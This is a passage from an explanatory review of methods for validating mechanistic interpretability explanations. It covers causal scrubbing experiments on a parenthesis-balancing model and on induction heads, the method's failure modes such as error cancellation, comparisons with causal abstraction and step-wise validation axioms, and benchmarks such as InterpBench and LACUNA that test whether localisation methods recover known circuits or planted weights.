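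The second hypothesis rules out those swaps by combining both checks into one feature, and the loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65. The new grouping also allows some swaps that the old one didn't, since a string that starts with ")" can now replace one with unequal counts. The loss on unbalanced strings fell too, to 0.18, although the new swaps should have raised it if the heads didn't respond to the first parenthesis. An 88% score alone wouldn't have revealed that the feature was slightly wrong. Chan and colleagues note that a hypothesis can score well when its feature is merely correlated with the one the network uses.

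The next hypothesis, which traced the signal back to L0H0, recovered 88%. When the researchers gave L0H0's output on these paths a random value instead, the score was still 84%. The evidence for the claim about L0H0 is therefore only the difference of 4 percentage points, which the researchers report as significant.

To test how L0H0 represents the proportion, they had to deal with the fact that a proportion is continuous. Causal scrubbing only swaps inputs whose feature values match exactly. The researchers therefore wrote a formula φ(p) that predicts the head's output from the proportion p:

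φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close) / 2.

Here h_open and h_close are the vectors that the head writes for open and close parentheses, and they point in almost opposite directions. The researchers then rewrote the head's output as φ(p) plus a remainder, which they treated as irrelevant. Replacing the remainder at random left the score at 88%, so the formula seems to capture the part of the output that matters here. The test doesn't check whether L0H0 calculates p correctly on each string, because such an error would already have lowered the previous score.

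Performance fell most sharply when testing the claim that L2H1 reads a separate nesting result at each position, and the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. L2H1 responds to a failure at any position, and the algorithm now drew up to 40 separate inputs for it, so a rare error in the hypothesis could affect most runs. If each replacement had a 2% chance of falsely indicating a failure, 55% of strings with 40 positions would contain at least one false indication.

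Part of the problem was how the hypothesis defined the proportion. L0H0 attends mostly to its own position and later ones, but also somewhat to earlier ones, so the proportion it calculates differs slightly from the one in the hypothesis. Correcting the definition raised the score from 77% to 84%.

A more detailed hypothesis about L2H1 also reached 84% without this correction, by specifying which earlier layers supplied the information at each position. More detail permits more swaps, which should normally lower the score, but here drawing the layers' contributions from separate inputs seems to have weakened the false signs of failure. Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement was not a good reason to believe the hypothesis.

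The test of the final hypothesis ran the network on up to 51 different inputs at once and recovered 72%. The hypothesis combined two detailed accounts, and its loss of 1.22 was almost exactly the sum of their losses (0.53 and 0.68), so the errors in one account did not noticeably worsen those in the other.

The 72% score makes this result look better than it is. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed model. The scrubbed model is more accurate, at 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but its loss is high because it assigns very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Chan and colleagues knew that shuffled labels give a worse result than an uninformed guess, but chose them as the zero point because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses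 it does.

The remaining errors suggest a missing path. Before any scrubbing, the researchers had found that L2H0 pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only the nesting test, although the features attributed to it don't explain this. They have some evidence that L1H1, a head that every hypothesis left out, detects some nesting failures and passes this information to L2H0.

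### Case study: induction heads

The second case study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, studies a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the token that followed "urs" the first time, "ley", and raises its logit.

In the standard account, this takes two steps. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records which token came before, so the position of "ley" stores the fact that it follows "urs". The induction head then attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token found there. The match depends on the induction head's query, computed at the current position, and its keys, computed at earlier ones. Its values determine what it copies.

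The researchers measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens where repetition tends to help predict what comes next. The intact model's loss was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with those from another text raised it to 0.213. Loss recovered here is therefore a share of that 0.053 increase, not of the model's whole performance.

This version of causal scrubbing was also simpler than the general algorithm. It used the actual text for the paths kept in the hypothesis and a single alternative text for all other paths. The hypotheses were therefore mostly about where information flows, and less about which features it contains. The table gives the loss recovered when the researchers scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys or values separately, and to all three together.

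| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average behaviour of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces most of that exemption with a rule about three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
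| Adds special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered only 35%. Its three parts lost 49, 21 and 10 points when tested separately, which would leave 20% if the losses added up. Testing the parts separately therefore couldn't have given the joint score, but it did show that the queries were the weakest part. The researchers asked some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

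The researchers first refined the standard account, in which the induction heads' queries depend only on the current token's embedding. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and add a transformed version of it to the residual stream, and the induction heads seem to use this too. The researchers included these contributions but took the first-layer heads' attention patterns from the alternative text, so that only their typical behaviour could help. This raised the joint score to 62%.

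The next refinement let the induction heads match on more than one token. In the Dursley example, " D" and "urs" both match the earlier occurrence, which is stronger evidence of a repeat than "urs" alone. Allowing the queries and keys to depend on the current token and the two before it brought the score to 76%.

The largest remaining error came from three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. These copies occur in different places in different texts, so taking the attention pattern from another text makes the heads attend to the wrong tokens. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed raised the score to 91%, but only because the explanation no longer included a claim about what those four heads do.

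The researchers then looked for a more specific claim that would score nearly as well. In the first layer, a head that attends to another copy of a token receives the same information as it would from the current token. So, for the queries, they split the output of each of the three heads into two parts. The first was what the head would output if it attended only to the current token. The second was the remainder, which they scrubbed. Testing the queries alone still recovered 97%. The joint score was 86%, because the researchers returned to their earlier, more restrictive treatment of the keys.

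In a final refinement, the researchers divided positions into typical and atypical ones for the previous-token head. The head often skips back past an apostrophe, for example, and attends more than usual to the current token at a full stop. Its attention pattern at a position could come from another text only if both positions were typical or both atypical. The joint score rose to 89%, even though the rule crudely treated several different exceptions as equivalent.

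The first hypothesis thus identified important components but left out much of the information that reaches them. The later scores warrant some caution because the researchers developed their hypotheses by looking at the scrubbed model's errors and attention patterns. A high score is less surprising after repeated adjustments to raise it than it would be for a prediction made in advance.

The same approach can test a published circuit. Variengien, who had worked on the IOI circuit, kept its attention heads along their proposed paths and allowed MLP layers on every path. All other paths received a prompt with the same template but different names. One author of Redwood Research's post later called the team's IOI results "mediocre" in the discussion of the post.

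### Reading off credit

Causal scrubbing scores a whole hypothesis, so a researcher who wants to know how much one part matters has to compare two hypotheses:

credit = loss recovered with the part − loss recovered without it.

In toy B, including b raises the score from 50% to 100%, so b gets 50 points. Features can be scored the same way. The first two hypotheses about parentheses contain the same heads and differ only in whether L1H0 and L2H0 carry information about the first parenthesis. That feature gets 5 points.

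Such comparisons are valid only between scores on the same scale. One percentage point corresponds to 0.043 of loss in the parentheses study but only about 0.0005 in the induction study, which is roughly 80 times smaller. The 89% score for induction heads therefore doesn't show that researchers understood them better than the parenthesis checker, which scored 72%.

The hypotheses being compared should also be about equally specific. A trivial hypothesis, that the parenthesis model's output indicates whether the string is balanced, scores 100% because it permits swaps only between outputs for strings with the same label. If adding detail lowers the score, the drop measures how much of the behaviour the added claims get wrong.

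A component's credit also depends on what else the hypothesis includes. Add a third component c to toy B, so that all three copy the bit and the output is min(1, a + b + c). Using one shared random input for the irrelevant components, as the algorithm does, gives these scores:

| Components in the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Any one | 50% |
| Any two | 50% |
| All three | 100% |

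Component b gets 50 points if it is included first, 0 if second and 50 if third. If each irrelevant component had a separate random input, a hypothesis with one component would recover 25%, and b would get 25, 25 and 50 points. As with ablation, b's contribution depends on the order in which components are included, so a single number can't describe it.

The total score also doesn't always distinguish redundancy from synergy. If the components of toy C, whose output is a × b, copy the same random bit, calling b irrelevant again recovers 50%. But the errors fall on different inputs. Toy B goes wrong when the bit is 0, because resampling can set b to 1 and switch the output on, while toy C goes wrong when the bit is 1, because resampling can set b to 0 and switch the output off. Reporting the loss separately for each label would distinguish them, just as it revealed the problem with the first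 hypothesis about parentheses.

To rank every component, a researcher would need a separate hypothesis for each. A practical search starts at the output, resamples each node that feeds into it, keeps those whose replacement does the most damage, and repeats the process upstream from them. ACDC automates such a search over connections, and one of its developers wrote in the discussion of Redwood Research's post that causal scrubbing had inspired it. The search finds which parts matter, but a person still has to propose what information they carry before scrubbing can test it.

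## What can a passed or failed scrubbing test prove?

Causal scrubbing tests the prediction that, if a hypothesis is exactly right, making every swap it permits will leave the average loss unchanged. If the loss rises by more than sampling noise can explain, something in the hypothesis is wrong. If the loss doesn't rise, the prediction was correct, but false hypotheses can also make correct predictions. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), one of the method's developers regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and preferred to say that it works out a strong prediction, which researchers can compare with the truth.

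### What a low score rules out

A low score counts against the hypothesis as a whole, which usually combines many claims about which components matter, what information each one carries and what is irrelevant. The score doesn't show which claim is false. To find out, the researchers in the parentheses study had to compare related hypotheses and look at which strings the scrubbed model got wrong.

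The formal hypothesis may also be stronger than the researcher intended. Causal scrubbing gives each branch its own input, so a later component can receive a combination of activations that no single input would produce. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) point out in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that this can push the component's activation outside its normal range. A failure still refutes the formal hypothesis, which implies that such combinations are harmless. But a researcher could keep the informal claim that a head carries a certain feature and drop the claim that its activation can be swapped independently of the others.

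An intermediate score is harder to interpret. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to permit a swap only if the feature values match exactly, yet accept hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. In one simple case, the score did track how wrong the hypothesis was. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a small program that adds four digits in a fixed order, then scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits. The squared error was 0 for the correct hypothesis and 68.2 with shuffled labels. The incorrect hypotheses fell between these values, with higher errors for those that got more of the steps wrong. The score is less dependable for a model that makes mistakes, which this program never did.

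### How errors cancel

Scheurer and colleagues built their examples by hand, so they knew the correct explanation of each one. They did not test trained networks and make no claim about how often the same failures occur in them.

In one example, the input is a list of digits followed by a last number that is either −1 or +1. The right answer is the total, but the model always adds an unwanted 2, so its absolute error is 2 on every input. The false hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant. Scrubbing therefore replaces it with the last number from a random input, which gives four equally likely cases:

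| Last number in the original input | Last number the model receives | Error before scrubbing | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100% of the loss, even though the model uses the last number. Scrubbing makes some answers better and others worse, and the changes cancel. This can't happen if the model has zero loss on every input, because scrubbing can't improve any answer. Cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly.

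Their other example has two random bits as input, and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The model returns the first bit, but the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The average error is 0.5 with or without scrubbing, which Scheurer and colleagues report as 100% of the loss recovered. But shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered gives 0/0. The example still shows cancellation, but the score is undefined for a model that does no better than shuffled labels.

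A false hypothesis can even make the scrubbed model score better than the original. Suppose a model outputs the right answer plus two noise terms, which are always both +1 or both −1. The noise adds up to ±2, so the squared error is 4. If a hypothesis treats the two terms as unrelated, scrubbing draws them from separate inputs. They then cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. Redwood Research describes this effect and gives an experiment on the parenthesis checker as a real example.

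Leaving out a component that works against the right answer can have a similar effect. If a hypothesis about IOI leaves out the negative name movers, scrubbing replaces their outputs with ones from other prompts, which don't specifically suppress the correct name. The resulting gain in performance can hide the loss from scrubbing another component that the hypothesis wrongly leaves out.

### Explanations that permit the same swaps

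Causal scrubbing uses a feature only to group inputs, so it runs the same test for any two features that group them in the same way. Suppose that the first number in every input is 1, 3, 6 or 8. The test then can't distinguish a component that detects whether this number is greater than 3 from one that detects whether it is even. The two explanations disagree about 5, but no input in the dataset starts with 5. Adding inputs on which the features differ would solve the problem, if the researcher thinks of the alternative explanation.

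The test also doesn't check how the network computes a feature inside the part matched to a single node. A hypothesis with one node for "sorts the list" doesn't specify which sorting algorithm the network uses. Scheurer and colleagues give an example with two digits from 1 to 9, where the network and the hypothesis use different formulas to reach the same true-or-false answer. The error after scrubbing was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. One reader noted that the formulas agree only when both numbers have the same sign, so the explanation could fail on other data. Splitting the node into steps would let scrubbing test the formula.

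A hypothesis can also pass because it permits almost no swaps. Jenner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every node of the explanation stores everything it receives. No two different inputs are then interchangeable at any node, so the hypothesis always passes.

A very specific feature can cause the same problem by accident. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other positions. A web dataset probably contains only one such text, so the algorithm can only replace it with itself. It would therefore help to report the score together with the number of different inputs available for each swap.

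### Which number to report

Scheurer and colleagues advise researchers to make hypotheses specific, to be careful with models that perform poorly, and to examine the loss on individual inputs instead of relying on the average. In the example with the unwanted 2, scrubbing lowers the average error from 2 to 1 on inputs that end in +1 and raises it from 2 to 3 on inputs that end in −1. Even a different summary number can expose the mistake. The table assumes three digits before the last number:

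| Measure | Correct hypothesis | "The last number is irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, absolute error | 100% | 100% |
| Loss recovered, squared error | 100% | 96% |
| Average size of the change in error | 0 | 1 |
| Average distance from the original output | 0 | 1 |

The problem is only faintly visible in squared error but clear in the last two measures, because positive and negative changes cannot cancel in them. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one reader argued that researchers should always compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, since two models can have the same average loss and behave quite differently.

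A developer of the method objected that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which may not matter to someone who wants to know why a model does well on average. The reader replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset could be crucial on another. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. Average loss is enough to explain average performance on a given dataset, while comparing outputs is better for claims about how the model reaches each answer or how it will behave on other data.

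#### Testing against an adversary

Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. In the two-bit example, the adversary could add that the first bit matters only when the second is 1. Scrubbing then leaves inputs whose second bit is 1 alone, and the model is always wrong on those. It swaps only inputs whose second bit is 0, where the model was always right. The error rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which exposes the false hypothesis.

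This adversary cannot expose the mistake in the example with the unwanted 2. The scrubbed model receives −1 and +1 as often as before, however finely the adversary groups the inputs. The error in each case is 2 plus the received number minus the original number, so the average stays at 2. A stronger adversary could choose the replacements directly. If it always inserts +1, the average error rises to 3 and loss recovered falls to 75%.

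Another participant in the discussion proposed this stronger version and pointed out that it differs from adding detail to the hypothesis. Scheurer and colleagues expected looking at the worst case to prevent cancellation, but warned that a maximum would probably be less informative than an average about how wrong a hypothesis is.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Causal abstraction also covers swaps that should change it. It treats the network and the explanation as two causal models and requires that matching changes to both have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach into a general theory.

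The practical test is an interchange intervention. Take Redwood Research's three-number network, which should answer "true" if either of the first two numbers is greater than 3, with unit A checking the first number:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 7). The answer is "false".
2. Replace A's activation with the one it has on a source input, (8, 0, 4).
3. Make the same change in the explanation. A's feature is now "true", so the explanation predicts "true".
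4. Check whether the network's answer has changed to "true" as well.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it.

Comparing the explanation's output directly with the model's catches both of the false hypotheses that passed because of cancellation. In the example with the unwanted 2, the explanation ignores the last number and the extra 2, so its output never equals the model's and its accuracy is 0% even before any swap. However, the 0% score doesn't reflect that the explanation gets the rest of the sum right. This comparison also requires the explanation to produce the same kind of output as the model, whereas causal scrubbing does not.

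Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it unfolds the network into a tree, which lets two later nodes that read the same component receive its activation from different inputs. Suppose we explain component B as passing on only a bit x, when it also passes on a number r. One later node outputs x + r, another outputs r, and the network subtracts the second from the first. If an interchange intervention replaces B for both nodes together, r cancels and the answer is right. Causal scrubbing can give the nodes different values of r, which makes the answer wrong. An interchange intervention on the later nodes would also reveal the mistake.

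Interchange tests avoid the exponential computation that unfolding requires in causal scrubbing. Jenner and colleagues note that the computation for one interchange test grows only linearly with the size of the explanation. Both methods usually check only the final output, so an explanation can include imaginary steps that don't affect it.

### Checking each step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, check the intermediate steps directly. They divide the network into a chain of components, usually layers or blocks, and require an explanation with the same number of steps. The researcher must also supply two translators for each step. One reads a feature from the network's activations, and the other turns a feature back into activations. A valid explanation has to satisfy four axioms:

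- **Component equivalence.** Given the features read from one layer, the explanation's next step produces the features read from the next layer.
- **Prefix equivalence.** The features still match when the explanation runs from the start to that step without corrections from the network.
- **Component replaceability.** Replacing one layer with the explanation's step leaves the network's final output unchanged.
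- **Prefix replaceability.** Replacing all layers up to that point also leaves the output unchanged.

Each condition must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. A researcher can estimate the error rate ε, with a confidence interval, by counting violations on a test set that needs no labels.

The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a known explanation of a network that does modular addition and on a new explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables has a solution. The transformer apparently does this by trying different assignments of true and false to the variables.

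These checks can reject an explanation that predicts the right outputs through the wrong steps, which scrubbing might accept. They can also accept an explanation that scrubbing rejects. In toy B, for example, both components copy a bit, and the explanation says that a carries it. One translator reads the bit from a, and the other turns a bit x back into a = x and b = 0. Every step matches and every replacement gives the right output, so all four axioms hold with an error rate of 0. But the hypothesis that b is irrelevant recovered only 50% of the loss under causal scrubbing, because scrubbing doesn't hold b at 0.

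The axioms are correct in this case, since the network can run on *a* alone, but they don't test whether *b*'s normal variation matters. They also require discrete features and working translators, while scrubbing requires only a rule for grouping inputs.

### How researchers use the method now

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate an explanation. But researchers seem to cite scrubbing more often than they run it in full. In a later review of the original post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote that few people had built on it, because it is awkward to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field puts little emphasis on checking whether explanations are faithful. The low scores that explanations received helped convince his team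 to stop working on interpretability.

Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models. Their own scrubbing tests had largely supported an existing explanation of modular addition, and others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. The researcher agreed that low scores were partly why the method had not been widely adopted.

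Causal scrubbing has most visibly influenced how researchers ablate components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. Many circuit studies only replace activations with those from other inputs, as Senthil Kumar does, or use a simpler ablation. For example, *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, sets everything outside its proposed circuit to zero.

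These checks suit the output of a circuit search, which is a list of components or connections with no claim about what information they carry. A researcher can ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives, and with mean ablation this takes only one run per input. Causal scrubbing needs a feature for each node, which the search does not supply, as well as enough inputs that share the feature's value and many random samples. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, says that scrubbing performs fewer interventions than other methods. Scrubbing does allow fewer kinds of swap, but it doesn't take less computation, because a single run may replace almost every activation.

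Scrubbing is also harder to pass than an ordinary circuit test, because it intervenes on the connections inside the circuit, which an ordinary test leaves intact. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies networks trained with most of their weights at zero, which should make them unusually easy to explain. It checks its circuits with mean ablation and reports that causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy and that the circuits do not fully pass it.

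Passing a simpler test such as mean ablation therefore shows only that a circuit can produce the behaviour when everything else is held at its average, not what its components compute. Even that result depends on the type of ablation. Senthil Kumar's 64-connection circuit for completing docstrings in Gemma-3-1B was selected to work with corrupted activations, but had an accuracy of 0 under mean ablation.

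Shlegeris doubts that faithful explanations of large models are feasible, and recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. That would test whether a method is useful, but a useful method could still rest on a wrong explanation of the network.

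## Which methods find the right components when the answer is known?

To test whether a method finds the right components, researchers need a network in which they already know which components are right. Circuits found by hand are a poor reference because they can leave out components that affect the answer. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation of each component in GPT-2 small, one at a time, with its activation from a different IOI prompt. Replacing some components outside the published circuit changed the model's answer more often than replacing some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer's activation changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the circuit leaves that layer out because Wang and colleagues built it from attention heads. Using an attribution method to identify the right components would be circular, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues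 (2026) point out in *LACUNA*, because the test would measure only agreement with that method.

Researchers can establish which components are right in three ways, and "right" means something different in each. They can build a known program into a network, in which case the right components are those that carry out its steps. They can confine chosen information to chosen weights during training, in which case the right weights are those that training changed. If the network is small enough, they can also intervene on every component, in which case the right ones are those that change the output when altered alone.

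### Mechanisms built into the network

Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, including the one in which Miller and colleagues compared zeroing with resampling. It sets every weight, so its user knows what each head and MLP layer does. But compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and each program variable has its own part of the residual stream.

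Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits and more natural weights, so they trained 86 transformers to carry out known programs. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component or a layer, then trained the network on three objectives:

1. Swap in a component's activation from a second input, and match what the program outputs when its corresponding step receives the same swap.
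2. Swap the activation of a component that has no step assigned to it, and leave the output unchanged.
3. Give the right answer when nobody intervenes.

They added the second objective to an existing training method. Without that objective, components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer, even though the network passed every swap on the components inside. They trained the network until it passed all swaps of both kinds on a validation set.

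Gupta and colleagues then compared five search methods on 16 of these networks. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a connection from the circuit above one from outside it. ACDC, which measures each connection by intervening on it, did significantly better than EAP and two versions of subnetwork probing, a method that learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG with ten steps. They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to show that two methods are equal. The ranking also varied between networks, and on one of them every method except EAP beat ACDC.

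A likely reason EAP did so badly is that the slope at a saturated point is a poor guide to the effect of a full swap, as in toy A. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks were perfect. On classification tasks, they used cross-entropy loss as EAP's metric. Its gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that answer, so when p is 0.999 the gradient is only −0.001. Small gradients alone can't spoil a ranking, since dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the order unchanged. EAP-IG also takes gradients at blended inputs, where the network is presumably less certain.

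#### Zero-ablation against the answer key

Gupta and colleagues also ablated single components to see whether the effects matched the intended circuits. Swapping or mean-ablating components outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in any of the 16 networks. Zero-ablating them changed some outputs in at least half of the networks. In the worst network, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of outputs, although swapping those components changed none. Zero-ablation also missed the circuit's components in another network, where zeroing them changed no outputs even though swapping them changed every output.

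The large effects that zero-ablation found outside the intended circuits may be real. The training objectives stop a component outside the circuit from responding to the input in any way that matters, but they allow it to write a constant that later layers need. Most of the outside components with large effects had nearly constant outputs. As in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, zeroing can therefore flag a component that is correctly left out of the known circuit. Gupta and colleagues could not explain all the cases, and they accept that some of their intended circuits may not be entirely accurate.

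The answer key is also less reliable for groups of components, because training swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time. When Gupta and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit together, accuracy dropped sharply in some networks, mostly those that output a number. In one of these, 28.9% of outputs were within 0.1 of the original and 84.1% were within 0.25. These errors could be the sum of many shifts that were each too small to count as a change.

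#### What compiled programs leave out

Compiled programs mostly lack the interactions that make component effects hard to add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching the component changed the output.

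The compiler's design explains this. Each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching a component affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs, such as a second count to compare with the first. The compiler adds no backup heads, and no later component compensates for the loss of an earlier one.

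InterpBench's trained networks probably inherit much of this simplicity, because training made each network's answer match the program's in all four runs that determine an interaction. The logits could still show interactions, since training on classification tasks constrained only which answer had the highest logit.

These benchmarks can therefore test the straight-line assumption, and EAP's poor results suggest that they do. They hardly test additivity, because their components rarely interact and a method that scores each component separately loses little accuracy. In GPT-2 small, the same method would score the name movers too low.

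Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, reasoning that a method that can't recover circuits in such small networks won't recover them in large language models. That inference is doubtful for EAP. If EAP failed because training had flattened the gradients, the failure comes from how the networks were made and may not occur in an ordinary language model. Success is also hard to generalize, because each network runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model has many behaviours that share components.

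InterpBench could also be used to test causal scrubbing, since each network comes with a description of what its components compute. A fair test would need false descriptions as well as the true one. So far, Gupta and colleagues have compared only search methods.

### Information planted in chosen weights

Researchers can test localisation methods on full-sized language models by planting information in neurons they choose. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in the MLP layers and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether localisation methods could find those neurons.

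Their other benchmark used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems, licences and addresses. Nobody knows which neurons store these texts, so Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons each method selected. If a method selected well, the model should no longer reproduce the target text but should still reproduce the others.

They compared five methods:

- **Zero-ablation** of each neuron by itself, scored by the rise in the model's loss on the text.
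- **Integrated gradients**, along a path from zero to a layer's actual activations.
- **Activation size**, the neuron's activation multiplied by the length of the vector it writes.
- **Slimming**, which learns a multiplier for every neuron, keeping the loss on the text low and the multipliers small.
- **Hard Concrete**, which does the same but pushes each multiplier towards exactly 0 or 1.

The table gives results for GPT-2 XL (first in each cell) and Pythia-2.8B (second), the two largest models on which the researchers ran all five methods. In the planted test, the researchers changed 0.1% of neurons and each method selected 0.1%. In the deletion test, they zeroed 0.5% of neurons.

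| Method | Planted neurons found | Fall in accuracy on the target text (points) | Fall on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% / 48.5% | 57.1 / 53.2 | 4.8 / 10.5 |
| Slimming | 35.4% / 48.3% | 57.8 / 45.1 | 6.4 / 7.0 |
| Zero-ablation | 14.3% / 16.5% | 46.1 / 25.9 | 4.8 / 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% / 18.0% | 40.8 / 30.3 | 3.4 / 2.1 |
| Activation size | 7.5% / 21.6% | 29.5 / 25.5 | 4.7 / 6.1 |
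| Random choice | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.3 |

Learned masks do best on both benchmarks, and zero-ablation and integrated gradients perform about equally well. Hard Concrete beat integrated gradients significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons on planted text and in all 6 on deletion, while Slimming did so in all 24 and 5 of 6. Chang and colleagues also report that all five methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks, with activation size last, but the table doesn't fully support this. On planted text, activation size found more neurons than either zero-ablation or integrated gradients in Pythia-2.8B, and more than integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B.

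The deletion test also measures how well deleting the selected components spares other texts, and the methods rank differently on this measure. Deleting integrated gradients' selections damaged them least in both models, partly because it erased less of the target.

#### Why exact scores lost to learned masks

The zero-ablation result is the most informative here because its scores and the deletion test both come from zeroing neurons. The only difference is that each score gives the exact effect of zeroing one neuron, while the test zeroes many together. Chang and colleagues conclude that single-neuron effects don't reliably predict the effect of removing a group. Computing the exact scores in GPT-2 XL also takes one run for each of 307,200 neurons, for every text.

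They suggest that learned masks did better because they adjust many neurons together, whereas the other methods consider each neuron individually. This explanation fits zero-ablation well but integrated gradients less well, since the path they describe moves all of a layer's neurons together, although it treats each layer separately.

In Toy B, zeroing a and b one at a time gives both a score of 0. A mask that has to keep the metric at 1 with as few components as possible must keep one of them, so it finds at least half of the mechanism. But deleting only that component would leave the metric at 1, because the other one is still there.

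#### Errors in the answer key

Planted weights are an imperfect answer key because training may not use all the weights it is allowed to change, and a method is right to leave out the unused ones. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their results suggest that it may have happened. In GPT-2 small, integrated gradients found 20.5% of the planted neurons when training could change 1% of neurons and 53.5% when it could change only 0.1%, even though the smaller set is harder to find by chance.

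The benchmark can also penalize a correct answer. Suppose a and b in toy C both have to be 1 for the model to recite a sentence, and a was already 1 before the planting, so training changes only b. Zeroing a would still prevent the recitation, so a method that ranks a highly is correct about the mechanism, but the benchmark counts that ranking as a mistake because training didn't change a.

Another problem with naturally memorised texts is that they seem to share neurons. When Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one postal address, GPT-2 XL also forgot other addresses. The method may have selected too broadly, or the model may store related texts in the same neurons. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations without an answer key.

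#### Confining data to single weights

LACUNA extends the planting approach to models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues drew 1,200 random profiles from PANORAMA, an existing dataset of personal details for invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about the people in a group updated only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text updated all of them. Chang and colleagues had trained on the planted sentence alone, without ordinary text to maintain their models' general abilities.

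Boglioni and colleagues used the models to test whether unlearning methods, which try to remove information from a trained model, change the weights that hold that information. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A method that was given the correct weights scored 0.915. Yet the two were almost equally good at stopping the model from outputting the addresses. A change in behaviour is therefore no evidence that a method has found where the model stores the information.

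When the researchers fine-tuned the models on other personal details, the method with the correct list let the fewest email addresses resurface. For phone numbers and driving licences, the best ordinary method limited resurfacing equally well, so accurate localisation did not consistently help.

However, LACUNA can't be used to compare zero-ablation with integrated gradients. The weights for the three groups to be forgotten are a random 15% of the eligible weights, and therefore include roughly 15% of each neuron's weights in the eligible layers. No neuron or head is a better answer than any other, so LACUNA can't be used to test methods that score whole components.

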